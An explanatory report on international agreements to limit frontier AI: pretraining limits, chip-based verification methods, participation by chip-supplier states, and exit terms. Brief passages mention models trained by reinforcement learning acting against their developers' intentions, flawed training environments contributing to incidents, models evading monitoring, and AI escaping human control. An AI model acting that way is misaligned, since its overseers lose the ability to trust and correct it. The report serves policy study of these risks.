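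A limit on pretraining could also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, adds that the company uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

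Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments fear but harder to agree on, because each requires someone to design tests and decide what counts as passing. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if an independent body judges compliance, since the parties could improve a flawed standard over time.

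Another problem for the United States and China would be that their laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this by testing every model on the same text. That would be simplest for open-weight models, if the developer also publishes the version from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then test a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, but would need a laboratory's cooperation to test a closed American one.

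### Verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways the United States and China could check on each other, assuming that a government with large resources is trying to cheat. It recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a developer could spread a training run over many small sites.

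| Method | How it works | What it can detect or prevent | How ready it was in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Declared chips leaving the site | Usable at once, if governments allow access |
| Location checks | Chips answer signals from servers in known places | Chips that are not where their owner says | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
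| Records of computing | A data centre logs its work and a verifier repeats a sample of it | False records and unexplained computing time | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Bandwidth limits | Small groups of chips have fast links to each other but slow links to the outside | Stops the chips from usefully joining a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment, and inspections |
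| Secure processors | A tamper-resistant device next to the chip records samples of its memory | Work that does not match what the owner declared | One version needs up to two years of design and testing |
| Secure model tests | A protected part of a chip runs only code that both sides approve | A developer substituting a different model for the test | Basic versions expected soon, but perhaps not safe from governments |
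| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report breaches or answer inspectors' questions | Many kinds of breach | Strong precedent in other fields |

Location checks on chips rely on the speed of light. A chip that responds to a server within a hundredth of a second can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away from it, because the signal has to travel both ways. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in the chip's place.

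Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips could hinder training without preventing use, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, which could run a model for the public but could not efficiently train one with other groups.

Most of these methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology. Governments could start verification immediately by letting inspectors into their data centres. Combining several weak methods may also be enough. If inspections and whistleblowers each had an independent 40 percent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64 percent, just above the 61 percent needed in the earlier example.

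Checks are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every thousand secure chips after manufacture. If a government slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the examiners would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With 5,000 the chance would exceed 99 percent, but with 100 it would be under 10 percent. A secret training run needs thousands of chips, so these checks could help deter one. Stealing a finished model might require only one altered chip, which the examiners would almost certainly miss.

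Secrecy is the greatest obstacle. An inspection that shows what a data centre is doing may also reveal how to build a better model, much as arms inspections can reveal targets. Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, because Anthropic removed details that could help its competitors. International inspectors might also have to withhold evidence, and each government would then have to trust their conclusions without seeing the reasons for them.

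Secure processors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a chip had kept the rules. But each power would suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two secure processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their results differ. Other countries could rely on the same design if they trusted the two blocs not to collude, though the secret drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them some reason to worry that the blocs would.

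The parties would also need a way to respond to breaches without returning to a race. Aarne and Petrie assume in their model that any detected cheating ends the agreement, but inspectors will more often encounter something ambiguous, such as a refused visit. After a small breach, a government could accept stricter inspections for a time, though its rival might wonder how many secret sites it had.

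### Which other states have to take part

Even if the two leading powers could check on each other, other countries might go ahead without them. The economist Scott Barrett analysed a similar problem in a 1994 article, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He found that without outside enforcement, many countries will join an agreement only if cooperation gains them little more than acting separately, so agreements tend to stay small when cooperation would gain countries a lot.

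A simplified version of Barrett's argument shows why. Suppose each of 20 similar countries can adopt a restraint that makes it lose 10 but gives every country, itself included, a gain of 4. Two countries acting together would have a net loss of 2 each, but three would have a net gain of 2 each. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then abandon the restraint. A fourth country stays out because joining would bring it only 4 more at a loss of 10, and it already gains 12 from the other three. The agreement produces a total net gain of 210, compared with 1,400 if all 20 countries took part.

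If the benefit is only 0.6, restraint becomes worthwhile only when 17 countries adopt it together, so 17 join. But their total gain is 34, and even full participation would raise it only to 40.

An AI agreement could avoid this result if its members controlled something outsiders needed. In the first example, if a country that stayed out also lost access to chips worth more than 6 to it, the fourth country would join, and so would all the others. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used this approach by restricting trade with countries that did not take part. The two leading powers could make a stronger threat of this kind together than either can alone.

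AI also differs from pollution in that most countries could not train a leading model even if they wanted to, so they give up little today by holding back. The agreement mainly needs three kinds of country besides the great powers.

The chip suppliers matter most, because without their cooperation the two powers could not keep track of new chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that goes with them, and the Netherlands and Japan supply chipmaking machines. These suppliers are few enough to negotiate with individually. However, China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Taiwan would probably have to make a separate commitment, as it did with Pax Silica.

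More countries host data centres, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and, if its plans succeed, Kazakhstan. Inspectors would need access to each of them. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would probably affect universities and companies in many countries that are not part of the AI race.

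The draft's low limit on chips would make its ban on larger training runs hard to evade in secret, but would do much less to enforce its requirement that developers get approval for smaller ones. If each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the draft bans training. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week.

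A publisher of open-weight models could undo an agreement with a single release. Most of the best publishers are in the two leading powers, but France has Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates has released a model built on a Chinese one. Users can also keep improving models that have already been released. The agreement's rules on open-weight models therefore lose value with each capable model published before the agreement takes effect.

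### Starting with two powers or with the others

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with particular influence over AI. A small council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without other countries would last perhaps a couple of years. The first estimate may already be too long, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind at the end of 2026.

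The authors expect the two powers to attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where necessary. This is the great-power argument without qualification. A two-member council that decides who may own more than 16 chips comes close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about.

The alternative is to start with middle powers, capable states that are not among the leaders in AI. They would accept limits and then use their markets and their place in the chip supply chain to press the United States and China to join. Canada and its partners wrote the land mine treaty without the strongest powers, and Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment have more influence over AI than Canada had over mines.

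An agreement among middle powers would restrain very little at first, because limits that bound everyone except the two leading powers would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, so they would find it hard to withhold chips or tools from the United States. Middle powers are better placed to prepare ways to verify an agreement. They could keep registers of the chips on their territory, protect whistleblowers and pay for secure processors that both leading powers could later adopt.

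A third possibility is a larger founding group. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign first. That would give the Netherlands, France and Britain a say in the rules from the start, but would still leave out Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

### Terms of exit

Governments will hesitate to accept a limit if they can't see how it ends. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. The exit provisions in eight earlier agreements on arms and the environment mainly cover what happens when one member wants to leave, and none of the eight has criteria for ending the whole treaty.

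Finke judges possible conditions for an AI agreement by four standards, in order of importance:

1. The condition should reflect whether AI has actually become safe enough to develop further.
2. It should leave each state enough freedom to act on its own judgement.
3. Everyone should be able to tell whether the parties have met it.
4. It should have worked in earlier agreements.

No single condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed term is easy to check and has many precedents, but the risks may be just as great when it expires, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had progressed far enough, but governments that joined for different reasons would disagree about what the experts should assess. If Washington feared that AI would escape human control and Beijing feared mass unemployment, progress on controlling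 AI would not persuade Beijing to raise the limit.

Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The agreement would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can.

A member would have to give four months' notice to withdraw. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only about a quarter had shorter notice periods.

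Four months' notice gives much less protection against a member that leaves, because that member already has its chips and data centres. Larsen and colleagues warn that laboratories would keep finding better algorithms during a pause and could use them all at once when it ended, a build-up they call an overhang. A government could prepare in secret, give notice, and overtake a rival that had kept to the spirit of the agreement. The parties could reduce this danger by also restricting research on algorithms, though that would be hard to verify.

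Chips could also enforce the limit themselves. In one design that Aarne and Petrie examine, AI chips block forbidden work and need regular updates that all the major powers have approved. A government could not easily leave the agreement, because its chips would stop working or lose some of their functions. But any approving power could threaten to withhold the next update, and a government that found a way around the controls would gain a large lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules that can only be loosened would protect states from new demands. However, nobody could then tighten those rules after discovering a new danger.

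If only Washington and Beijing can raise the limit, other countries that agreed not to build their own advanced models must wait until the two rivals agree to let them. A fixed term would give these countries a set date to bargain, although the nuclear powers still got the permanent extension they wanted when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended.
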